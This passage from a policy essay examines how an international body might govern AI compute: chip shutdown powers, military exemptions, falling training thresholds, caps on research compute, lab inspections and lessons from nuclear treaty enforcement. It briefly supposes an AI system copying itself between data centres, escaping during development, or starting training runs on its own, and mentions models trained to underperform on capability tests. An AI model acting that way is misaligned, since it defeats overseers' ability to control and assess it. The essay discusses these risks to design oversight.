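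Property law is also more lenient towards inspecting property than taking it. The US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken property by giving union organisers a right to enter farms, but said that health and safety inspections would generally not count as takings. A long shutdown of a data centre would give its owner a stronger claim than an inspection would, though the outcome is uncertain because governments may stop dangerous uses of property. International bodies usually have immunity in national courts, so the owner might have nobody to sue if one of them shut down a data centre. The treaty would therefore need its own procedure for claims.

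The effect on investment depends on how often the body would use its power to shut sites down. If a 100-megawatt site had a 1% chance each year of a mistaken shutdown lasting a month, the expected loss would be about $2 million a year, or less than 0.1% of its revenue. Investors could accept that loss. They would find it much harder to price the risk that rival governments would use the shutdown power during a trade dispute.

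The most serious objection is that whoever holds the switch could misuse it, and sharing the switch among governments does not entirely remove that risk. Some designs require several governments to approve each licence. If all of them must approve, any one can stop every chip by refusing. If chips can be switched off only when all of them agree, any one can protect a violator. A majority rule avoids both problems but lets a bloc of countries act against the rest. The founders would have to decide whether chips keep running when governments disagree.

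Importing countries would still face American export controls even if no international body could switch off their chips. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Congress is close to barring sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. A register of chips could also be misused, since a corrupt government could use it to find and seize its opponents' chips. But the harm would be narrower than with the power to switch chips off, because a register alone cannot stop a chip in another country.

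### What delay would cost

Advocates of wide powers worry that a large cluster could finish a training run before governments act. If governments took ten days to respond, they would stop a 10^26 FLOP run on 200,000 H100s about four days before it finished, but they would be a week too late if the developer used a million. By then the developer could have copied the finished model's weights elsewhere, and shutting down the original data centre would no longer be enough.

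The delay would matter most in an emergency, such as an AI system copying itself from one data centre to another. Harack and colleagues rate agreements on detecting and responding to such emergencies as unverifiable today and only possibly verifiable after five years of effort. A switch would not help much if nobody knew which chips to turn off, so the body would need better monitoring before it could use its control well.

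Member states could speed up the response while keeping control of shutdowns. They could require every large data centre to test a shutdown procedure, and require their own regulators to use it within 24 hours of a warning from the body. But if the warning bound the regulator, the body would in effect control private compute. If the regulator could refuse, a government that supported the violator would have it do so. Excluding private compute from the body's control therefore does serious harm mainly where governments do not want to stop their companies.

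### Military computers

Existing AI agreements mostly leave out military uses. The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them, though a system that also has civilian uses remains covered. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI excludes national defence and lets members exempt activities that protect their national security, provided these activities respect international law. The UN General Assembly limited its scientific panel on AI to the non-military domain.

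Military exemptions are easier to apply to a finished product than to compute. A targeting system has a recognisable purpose, but the same chips can train both medical and military models. In 2022 the US Defense Department gave its main shared cloud contract to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, four of the five largest owners of AI compute. If one military customer made a whole data centre exempt, the body could be unable to see much of the private compute it was meant to watch.

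Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem with submarines. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement bans nuclear weapons but not naval reactors, and paragraph 14 lets a state withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a permitted military use. The state must promise not to make nuclear weapons with the material and must keep the agency informed of its total quantity and composition. The agency agrees to the timing and reporting arrangements but has no right to approve the military activity or learn classified information about it. Inspections resume when the material returns to peaceful use.

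A compute treaty could copy this by letting each state declare a number of exempt military chips. The size of the exemption would then set a limit on what the state could hide:

largest hidden run = exempt chips × effective speed per chip × time.

Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Exempting 5% of them would cover 100,000 chips, enough to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month. To prevent the exempt chips from completing such a run even in a year, the exemption would have to be limited to about 8,000 chips, and military planners would probably want many more.

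Chips are also harder to account for than uranium. Inspectors can measure reactor fuel when it comes back and compare it with the state's records. A chip used to train a forbidden model comes back unchanged, and the model may by then be on other machines. A promise about how the military will use exempt chips would therefore give less assurance than a promise about how many it has.

Distinguishing data centres from weapons may be more useful than distinguishing civilian from military owners. Harack and colleagues assumed, when designing their methods for data centres, that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work. A military could in principle prove that its data centre had stayed below a training limit without revealing anything else. Harack and colleagues also advise states to keep AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, which would let inspectors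 in without showing them a weapons programme.

Weapons themselves are much harder to check. Harack and colleagues judge that the ability to verify rules for AI-enabled weapons is very limited today and would still be limited after five years of effort. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Nobody could verify compliance by counting chips, because the promise concerns how a government will behave in a crisis.

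A body limited to civilian compute could still give useful assurance about companies. It could give assurance about a government only if the treaty capped the military exemption and let inspectors confirm that the non-exempt chips were where the government said they were.

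## Whether dangerous AI can be limited without directing research

A limit on training compute prevents a dangerous AI system only while training that system takes more compute than the limit allows, and research keeps reducing the amount needed. If the founders bar the body from directing research, it could enforce its limit on every chip in the world and still fail to prevent such a system. If they allow it to direct research, officials would have to decide which experiments other people may run.

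### Reasons to keep the body out of research

Many governments have committed to respect the freedom that research requires by joining the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. China has ratified the covenant, but the United States has only signed it. Governments do restrict some experiments, such as those on human subjects or dangerous viruses, but usually because the experiment itself could hurt someone. Discovering a more efficient way to train a model does not itself hurt anyone. To justify banning research into such methods, the body would need a convincing forecast of how other people would later use them, and experts disagree deeply about these forecasts.

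Dangerous work is also hard to tell from useful work. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer, began largely as safety research and then helped turn language models into popular products. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) bases its proposals on the view that most research will probably mix safety with capabilities, and that companies know far more than a regulator about which work serves which purpose.

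Reviewers' mistakes could block safety research in particular. People who study how to control advanced models need access to those models, and some of their experiments use a lot of compute. A cautious reviewer would have reason to refuse these experiments, because the public would blame the reviewer for approving one that led to a catastrophe but wouldn't know if a refusal had kept a safety method from being developed.

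Reviewers would also learn secrets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had deep access to Anthropic's internal evidence for the report *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". An international body's reviewers would answer to governments that compete with one another, so they would be more tempted to pass on such information. Even an honest body could reveal secrets through its decisions, because if it banned one training method out of ten, everyone would know which one worked.

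### How research wears down a threshold

If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor *g* each year, then

compute needed after *t* years = compute needed today ÷ g^t.

A capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need 27 times less (about 3.7 × 10^24) after three years of threefold annual gains, or 1,000 times less (10^23) if the annual gains were tenfold. The table adds two other rates and converts each result into the number of H100-class chips needed to finish the run in ninety days at the speed assumed earlier. Today the run would need about 32,000 chips.

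| Gain per year | FLOP needed after three years | Chips for a ninety-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,400 |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,200 |
| 5.3-fold | 6.8 × 10^23 | 220 |
| 10-fold | 10^23 | 32 |

Nobody knows exactly how fast the compute needed for a given level of AI performance is falling. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to predict text to a fixed standard had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a range of five to fourteen months. That is a gain of about 2.8-fold a year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. In early 2025, Amodei guessed that the gain was about fourfold a year.

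Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, dispute what such averages mean. They could trace less than a hundredfold of the estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 to improvements that help small models. Much of the rest came from changes whose benefit grows with scale, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If they are right, a limit that kept all training runs small would lose its effect more slowly than the average rate suggests. A compute limit could also slow research by itself, since researchers need compute to test their ideas.

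Algorithmic progress may be speeding up, however, because AI now does part of the research. METR estimated that the performance of Anthropic's models on well-specified tasks is improving about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably comes from AI's help. Performance also depends on how much compute the company has. But if the pace of algorithmic progress doubled too, a threefold yearly gain would become ninefold, so the tenfold case is no longer far-fetched.

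This is the main reason Scher and colleagues would restrict research in MIRI's draft agreement. The draft would ban training runs starting at 10^24 FLOP and require no permission for runs below 10^22. A capability that needs 10^24 FLOP now would need only 10^22 after about four years if training became three times as efficient each year, or after two years if it became ten times as efficient each year. Sixteen H100s could then produce it in less than three weeks. The agreement is meant to last much longer than two to four years, so it would control work on better training methods and more efficient AI chips. It would also control work on training across scattered or consumer-grade machines, because such methods would defeat the limits on clusters as well.

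A ban on research is much harder to check than a limit on chips, since small experiments can run on hardware that the draft leaves unregulated. But a ban that some researchers evaded could still be worth having. If it cut the yearly gain from threefold to 1.5-fold, a hundredfold improvement would take more than eleven years instead of about four.

Another drawback of leaving research alone is that unused discoveries accumulate while regulators hold back large runs. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls this a "software overhang". When regulators approved a large run, its developer could use all the discoveries at once, and capabilities might jump. Rivals could also steal the discoveries in the meantime.

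### Falling thresholds and capability tests

The body could leave research alone and lower its threshold on a fixed schedule. If the schedule assumed threefold annual gains, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would fall to 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 3.7 × 10^24 after three. If the true rate were tenfold, the threshold after three years would be 37 times too high. If it were 1.8-fold, the threshold would be more than four times too low, and companies would need permission for harmless runs. Instead of a fixed schedule, the EU AI Act has the European Commission amend its thresholds when algorithms or hardware improve.

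A falling threshold eventually reaches a level that nobody can enforce. If the computing power needed for a given result fell threefold each year, a run that needs 32,000 chips today would need only 100 after about five years. If it fell tenfold each year, that would take two and a half years. Inspectors could not easily find so few chips, and faster chips would bring the date closer. Until then, the body can lower the threshold on a schedule without any power over research. This postpones the problem for a few years, which is useful if governments spend them preparing something better.

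Capability tests could replace the guesswork in a schedule, as they would for the expert panel that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose. The AI Futures Project would use test results to adjust how much compute companies may use for research, and would keep some tests private so that companies could not prepare for them. Scientists could still choose their own methods, because the body would judge only what the resulting model can do.

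Testing a model after training, however, can't prevent harm the model might do during training. A company might also train its model to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on the tested tasks and by reviewing the company's research for signs of deception. Nobody can test a model that its makers don't declare, and more people can train one in secret as the compute needed falls.

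### Capping the share of compute spent on research

Some researchers propose slowing AI progress by limiting the share of its compute that a company can use to improve AI. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what "pacing" the frontier would involve, and warns that policymakers will adopt a flawed version if nobody works out a better one. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe a detailed way to do it.

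Each company would first log every job its chips run, recording the hours of chip time, the type of chip, who ran the job, and details such as the model involved and whether the output feeds into training. The company would then convert the hours into a common unit, since one new chip can do the work of several old ones. Finally, it would use both AI and people to classify the jobs. Work would count as capabilities research if it improved capabilities at all, even if it also improved safety.

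The company would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with short descriptions of about thirty projects that it had not classified as capabilities research. These would be chosen at random, with larger projects more likely to be selected. If a tenth of the compute labelled as other work actually went to capabilities research, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one such project, though a reader would still have to recognise it from the description. Finally, an outside auditor would verify the disclosure.

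Dean and Larsen illustrate the change with an invented company.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research, including customer traffic used for training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The company could earn more from customers while it slowed down, and its safety research would nearly triple. The starting figures are plausible. In the example, other research takes about 6% of all research compute before the change, and Anthropic voluntarily estimated that safety work took about 6% of its own research compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that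 companies report how they allocate compute, and in it Anthropic promises to give outside evaluators the access they need to check.

On their group's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent disaster, and want governments to use it to agree on something more durable.

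Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method could not verify a slowdown if companies tried hard to cheat, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of a company's total compute, a company under a 15% cap might be using 21%, two-fifths more than the cap allows. The slowdown would be weaker but still large, because the company in the example started at 66%. However, the checks would not give a rival proof of strict equality.

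By the definition used so far, such a cap directs research, though much less than a list of forbidden experiments would. Every experiment remains lawful, and a company with spare allowance can study whatever it likes. But a company that has used up its allowance can start a new project only if the classifier places the project outside the cap, so the classifier determines what the company's scientists may study.

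Much therefore depends on how capabilities research is defined, and Dean and Larsen admit they cannot define it precisely. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, think its boundaries are too unclear to measure perfectly. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than let dangerous work escape the cap, and they would ignore projects that use little compute. Counting broadly makes the cap harder to evade, but some safety research would have to compete for the restricted allowance.

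They point out that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does. A similar rule could cap all research together, so nobody would have to judge what each project was for. If the example company's research were limited to 20% of its compute and safety kept its 6% share of research, safety would get just over 1% of the company's compute, compared with up to 11% under Dean and Larsen's scheme. The company could choose to give safety a larger share, but competition would push it towards a smaller one.

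The AI Futures Project suggests requiring publication instead of judging what counts as safety research. Companies might have to spend 70% of their compute on outside customers and 25% on safety research, and publish nearly all the code and results from the safety part. A company that used that part for capabilities research would bear the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. This would discourage misuse, but any more efficient training methods the work produced would also reach developers outside the scheme and make everyone's compute thresholds less effective. The group would start with a safety share of only 5%, low enough to be tolerable even if companies spent it all on capabilities.

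It might be possible to give safety research more compute without cutting capabilities research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that takes the extra compute from its customers, mostly early on. In the basic version of the model, this cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. Both results come within one percentage point of the best rule tested that also cuts capabilities research. But the model assumes that the regulator limits how long any capability may be delayed, which rules out the long halt that MIRI wants. Someone would still have to decide what counts as safety research.

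The AI Futures Project suggests a different rule, under which companies could use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier for AI research. This delay is far longer than the 60 to 90 days in Amodei's plan. People could still study anything, but auditors would have to recognise when a model was helping with AI research, and safety researchers might lose access to the newest models unless the rule exempted them. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, think a compute cap is about as good as a delay or slightly better. They would ideally use both, because a cap slows progress immediately and a delay has more effect in the long run.

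National regulators, rather than the international body, could run any of these schemes by classifying the work and hiring the auditors. The body could then compare the totals they publish, but it would depend on the regulators' honesty.

### Inspectors inside the laboratories

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes a much more intrusive method called whole-lab inspection. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, where they could read messages, code and records of computing jobs, and question employees. They could look for capabilities research among the jobs that used the most compute, limit how long AI agents worked unsupervised, and stop AI systems from starting training runs on their own.

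Inspectors could also restrict post-training, the later stage of training that develops particular skills. An approved list might include training for safety, medicine or computer-checked code, and inspectors could block the release of a model whose general abilities had risen too much. An approved list would clearly direct research, because scientists would have to show that their subject was on it.

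The method needs no new technology, and people who can ask questions may learn more about a research project than a network tap would reveal. The proposal is less convincing on secrecy. According to the proposal, inspection would change little because states can already steal most of what AI companies know by bribing employees or breaking into computers. But theft takes time and sometimes fails, while an inspector could learn a new training method on the day it worked. If the inspector's government later left the agreement, it would keep that knowledge. The argument is stronger for a limit on automated research, because inspectors could often check compliance from job records and the activity of AI agents, without studying how each new algorithm works.

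### Research exemptions and CERN

Existing AI law mostly exempts research. The EU AI Act does not apply to systems and models that developers build and use solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, apart from tests in real-world conditions. The Council of Europe's convention on AI has a similar exemption for systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

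Both exemptions make sense if harm begins when people outside the laboratory encounter a system. They are poorly suited to the dangers that worry MIRI, because an AI system could escape during development and a new algorithm could spread without any product being released. A company that used its strongest model only to develop the next one could also argue that the EU's exemption covered it. A compute treaty that copied this wording would exempt the training runs it was meant to limit.

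CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is an example of an international body that does research without directing anyone else's. Its member states pay for shared machines, and its 1953 founding convention excludes military work and requires CERN to publish its results or otherwise make them available. The convention gives CERN no authority over what physicists do elsewhere. But CERN's committees choose which experiments use its accelerators, and because CERN has the world's most powerful collider, a physicist whose proposal they reject may be unable to do the experiment anywhere else.

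An AI laboratory on this model would fit within a narrow mandate and could do useful safety research. It could not stop thresholds from becoming less effective over time, and they would lose effectiveness faster if it published more efficient training methods.

### The request to pause cryptography research

A government may ask for research to stop even where no law lets it order that. In December 2026 The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency wanted any further work done by a small team that coordinated closely with it (Faisal 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reports that the Trump administration asked for a pause, and adds that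 it is unclear whether all the companies complied. One fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the work. The NSA has since disputed the reports (Barrett 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), the two companies said they had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They did not announce a pause, and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

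That argument is strong in cryptography because newer encryption standards do not share the weaknesses, so early discovery gives defenders time to switch. It is weaker for research that might lead to an uncontrollable superintelligence, since nobody has a fix ready and the first discovery could itself cause the disaster.

A compute limit would have addressed only part of the NSA's concern. VandeHei reports that the companies have not broken the encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough compute. A limit might therefore delay the final attack, but the companies had already found the weaknesses.

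A clause that kept an international body out of research would not have prevented this request, which came from a national government. VandeHei compares the NSA's wider scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime". Companies under such a regime have no published rule to appeal to. An international body could hardly work in secret like this, because its member governments would expect to know which research it had asked companies to stop. Any of those governments could then tell its own scientists to pursue that research.

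## Whether a body that cannot punish can secure compliance

When a state breaks a compute agreement, someone has to detect the breach, rule on it and penalise the state, but one institution need not do all three. A body could inspect data centres and declare a state in breach while leaving every penalty to its members, much as the IAEA does with nuclear sites. A clause excluding enforcement would remove the body's power to punish but not its power to detect breaches and rule on them.

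Those two powers would already be more than most arms control agreements provide. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) sorts 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021 by how compliance is checked. In the strictest group, an independent body has a right of access and can confirm what states report. In weaker groups, states report on themselves with no check, or can only raise concerns with one another. The largest group, nearly 40% of the agreements, has no oversight at all. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

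States sometimes inspect each other instead of relying on an international body. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties. In treaties between two states, the parties' own inspectors carried out the inspections 95% of the time. In treaties with more members, an institution's staff did so 47% of the time, because hundreds of mutual inspections would be hard to coordinate. A compute agreement that began between the United States and China would therefore probably use American and Chinese inspectors. The body might still be useful to other countries as a judge of compliance, because governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as politically motivated.

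### The arithmetic of deterrence

A simple model shows how detection and punishment depend on each other. A state that considers only its own advantage will cheat if

gain from cheating > chance of detection × chance that others act × penalty.

Suppose a state would gain 10 from cheating and would lose 30 from the penalty. If other states always punish a proven violator, the chance of detection must exceed one-third to deter cheating. If they punish only half the time, it must exceed two-thirds.

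The model assumes that a violator keeps what it gained. If inspectors raise the alarm early enough for other states to stop the training run, the violator loses the gain and pays the penalty too. Cheating then stops being worthwhile once

chance of detection × chance that others act > gain ÷ (gain + penalty),

which is one-quarter with the same numbers.

| How often others act | Detection needed if the violator keeps its gain | Detection needed if it loses its gain |
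|---|---|---|
| Always | 33% | 25% |
| Three times in four | 44% | 33% |
| Half the time | 67% | 50% |
| Three times in ten | Even certain detection is not enough | 83% |

Better inspection can't fully make up for governments that will not act. AI Frontiers argues that hiding an unapproved training run from on-site inspectors could be about as hard as hiding a departing aircraft from air-traffic control. Even if that is right, a state that expects other governments to act only three times in ten still profits from cheating, unless they act in time to remove the gain.

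The size of the gain matters as much. If the gain were worth 40 instead of 10, even a certain penalty of 30 would not deter a violator that kept it. A government might value the gain that highly if it expected superintelligence to give it lasting dominance. A government that expected to lose control of the system would see no gain and would not need to be deterred.

The chance that other states act also depends on who the violator is. *Selective Enforcement and Revealed Preferences in International Security Organizations* (Kaplow, 2015) notes that security treaties nearly always leave punishment to individual states, which decide case by case. It finds that, among states that sought nuclear weapons, those with a stronger record of joining nonproliferation agreements were less likely to face sanctions or attacks on their nuclear facilities. Other governments seem to treat that record as a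 sign that gentler pressure will work, or that the state would be less dangerous with a bomb. They would probably be even slower to punish the United States or China, whose violations of a compute agreement would matter most.

### Whether states break treaties on purpose

The model assumes that states cheat when they calculate that it benefits them, which *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues is usually the wrong starting point. Governments have limited time and staff, so officials follow existing rules by default instead of repeatedly reconsidering whether to comply. When a state fails to comply, the cause is often vague wording, a lack of money or skill, or the time that large changes take. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on gases that damage the ozone layer, only about half its members had fully reported their consumption of these gases. Most of the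 others were developing countries that could not collect the figures without help.

On this view, a treaty body should settle disputes about meaning, send technical help and make each state's conduct visible. Visibility alone can deter some violations, because they benefit a state only while they stay secret. Chayes and Chayes also think a treaty can work without perfect obedience, as speed limits do on American highways, where traffic often moves about ten miles an hour above the limit and the police mostly tolerate it.

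Much of this applies to compute. The treaty would bind states, but companies would own most of the chips, so each government would have to build a regulator that could control them. Some would fail for lack of engineers, others would disagree in good faith about what counts as a training run, and punishing them would achieve little. The highway comparison is less reassuring, because a few speeding drivers do limited harm, while someone who fears a single uncontrolled superintelligence cannot accept even one violation. Chayes and Chayes expect stricter standards where national security is at stake, citing the American pressure that ended plans for plutonium-reprocessing plants in South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s.

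In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), the political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom accept that compliance is generally high but doubt that this is much evidence about enforcement. They imagine a school board member who counts wrong notes at orchestra concerts and finds no more of them in a district that cut rehearsals than in one that did not. The orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music. States likewise choose which treaties to sign, and they rarely sign ones they expect to break.

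Downs and colleagues call a treaty deep if it makes states behave very differently than they would have without it. Many famous treaties look shallow by this measure. The American-Soviet SALT II agreement of 1979 allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. Most of the cuts in ozone-damaging gases came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol.

In one model, two countries each charge a 100% tariff and consider lowering it together. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal. To sustain a 5% cut, each country must be ready to answer cheating with two periods of high tariffs. Even the threat of permanent high tariffs cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

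World trade followed a similar course. Under the older General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, either party to a dispute could veto the ruling, and members authorised retaliation only once. When governments agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization (WTO), where retaliation goes ahead unless every member objects. The ambitious naval treaty that the great powers signed in Washington after the First World War had no such means of enforcement. Japan broke it systematically, and the United States failed to detect most of the violations. American politics limited the response to those it did detect.

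Downs and colleagues also have awkward cases to explain. The American-Soviet treaties of the late 1980s and early 1990s required deep cuts in weapons but had no provision for punishment. Downs and colleagues reply that the cuts look deep only in comparison with a Soviet system that was disappearing. That explains some of the cuts, but it also suggests that deep agreements can last without anyone to punish violations, as long as they serve each side's interests.

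The disagreement matters less for a modest body than for an ambitious one. A compute register changes little about what companies do, so help and visibility could be enough to make it work. MIRI's draft agreement would make rivals give up a technology that many of them consider decisive, and nothing in the record Chayes and Chayes assembled shows that governments would do this without fear of a penalty. But the body need not impose the penalty itself. Downs and colleagues suspect that the most effective enforcement is decentralised, with individual states or domestic courts punishing violations.

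### What 224 studies found

A much larger collection of evidence favours enforcement. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman summarise their 2022 synthesis, written with colleagues, of 224 quantitative studies. The team converted the results to a common statistical scale and pooled the 82 better studies. Treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their intended effects. The team found no measurable effect from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea or security.

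The study then compared complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement in the treaties outside trade and finance. Of these four design features, only enforcement was associated with better results. This is a problem for a body whose main tools would be oversight and transparency. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties without enforcement are unlikely to be worth the effort.

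The evidence doesn't quite support a conclusion that firm. States choose whether to accept enforcement clauses, and those that accept penalties may be the ones that already intended to comply. The synthesis covered only treaties with more than two members, which leaves out the bilateral arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union. Its oversight category may also combine committees that read reports with inspectors who enter buildings. Poirier and Hoffman themselves want better studies of when each feature works.

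This definition of enforcement includes financial sanctions, but also expelling a state from the treaty's institutions, which requires neither an army nor a treasury. A clause that barred the body from "enforcement" without saying more could therefore prevent it from suspending a violator's vote or share of the benefits. To keep suspension available, the founders could forbid only fines and the use of force.

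It is also unclear whether compliance clauses drive states away. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a disarmament research group at Uppsala University, found no statistically significant link between states' failure to ratify arms control agreements and how intrusive the verification was, or whether the agreement had compliance and dispute procedures. This only slightly weakens the argument that a treaty must be mild to attract members, because negotiators usually remove clauses unacceptable to governments before anyone signs.

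### The nuclear record

The IAEA's founding statute of 1957 lets it impose some penalties itself. If a state misuses nuclear material, the agency's Board can suspend technical help and ask for the return of equipment. On the Board's recommendation, the General Conference of all members can also suspend the state's membership rights by a two-thirds vote. These penalties matter little to a government that wants a bomb. For heavier penalties, the Board refers the state to the UN Security Council, as *Governing dual-use technologies* describes.

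The agency's model inspection agreement of the early 1970s concentrated on material that states had declared. Inspectors counted and measured it often enough to notice if a significant quantity went missing. They could ask for a special inspection elsewhere but rarely had grounds to. Many governments were slow to accept even these inspections. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have 18 months to bring an agreement into force, but the average delay was nearly ten years, according to Kaplow. The share of members with an agreement in force rose from 55% in 1995 to 87% by 2010. Nobody had punished the laggards, many of which had little or no nuclear industry, so this is a point in favour of Chayes and Chayes.

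Iraq exposed the weakness of inspecting only what a state declares. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with new powers from the Security Council discovered a large secret enrichment programme. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a complex that the IAEA had been visiting regularly. The programme had also bought equipment from the United States and West Germany, whose export controls were supposed to be among the best. Because inspectors had lacked access, governments did not know about the programme and so could not judge or punish it.

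The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors wider access. A state that accepts it must declare nuclear facilities even if they hold no nuclear material, and inspectors can take environmental samples to look for traces of undeclared work. A compute treaty that covered only registered data centres would repeat the mistake of the 1970s. Its founders would do better to include wider access from the start than to ask for it after a scandal.

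Detection worked in North Korea, where IAEA inspectors arrived in 1992 and soon found signs that the country had produced more plutonium than it had declared. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two suspicious sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In April the IAEA's Board found North Korea in breach and referred the case to the Security Council, which asked it to comply but imposed no sanctions.

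A deal with the United States froze the plutonium programme in 1994 and collapsed in 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, left the treaty and tested a bomb in October 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions over the nuclear programme only after the test. The agency had learned enough by 1993 to reach a correct judgement, even without access to two sites, but nobody was willing to punish North Korea. Chayes and Chayes, writing just before North Korea refused access to those sites, had presented its acceptance of inspectors as a success for outside pressure.

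### Iran

Iran's case is the longest and includes nearly every kind of penalty. An opposition group revealed secret nuclear sites in 2002, so the first failure was again that inspectors lacked access. IAEA inspectors then investigated and found breaches, the Board referred Iran to the Security Council, and the Council imposed several rounds of sanctions. In a 2015 deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and intensive inspection in exchange for relief from sanctions.

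The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, although the IAEA was still confirming that Iran complied. As the sanctions grew heavier, Iran began to break the deal's limits. A penalty deters only if a state can avoid it by obeying, and the deterrence model doesn't account for the fact that states punishing at their own discretion can punish a state that has complied. A judge whose rulings the punishing states had to respect would help prevent this.

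On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board again found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in. UN sanctions returned that September. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026.

The bombing wrecked much of Iran's nuclear programme, but it also ended most of the inspections. Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since, and the IAEA last visited a working facility, the undamaged Bushehr power plant, in September 2026. Inspectors are supposed to check near-weapons-grade uranium every month, but they have been unable to verify Iran's stock of 440.9 kilograms since the June 2025 strikes, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). With further enrichment, that would be enough for as many as ten bombs. The IAEA also does not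 know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which its inspectors were due to visit on the day the attacks began.

Iran and the Western powers disagree about who is to blame for the halt in inspections. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of "stonewalling" and say no technical obstacle prevents a visit. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in October that Iran was legally obliged to grant access, according to *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (Al-Monitor, 2026). Iran replies that it cannot discuss monitoring while the American president threatens to bomb the same sites again. *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, quotes Iran's ambassador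 complaining that blaming Iran confuses cause and effect.

Whoever is right, Iran has faced more punishment than almost any other state under IAEA inspection, and the power the agency now lacks is access. An attack on a data centre could also leave inspectors without access. It would destroy the chips, but not a model whose developers had already copied the weights elsewhere, and the government would have strong reason to keep inspectors away from the copies.

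### Chemical weapons and Syria

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has stronger formal rights of access than the IAEA. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of another at short notice. The accused state cannot refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the organisation's Executive Council can stop the inspection. But Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that states tend not to use this right when a great power backs the suspect. Accusing a state backed by Russia or the United States harms the accuser diplomatically, and an inspection that found nothing would embarrass it.

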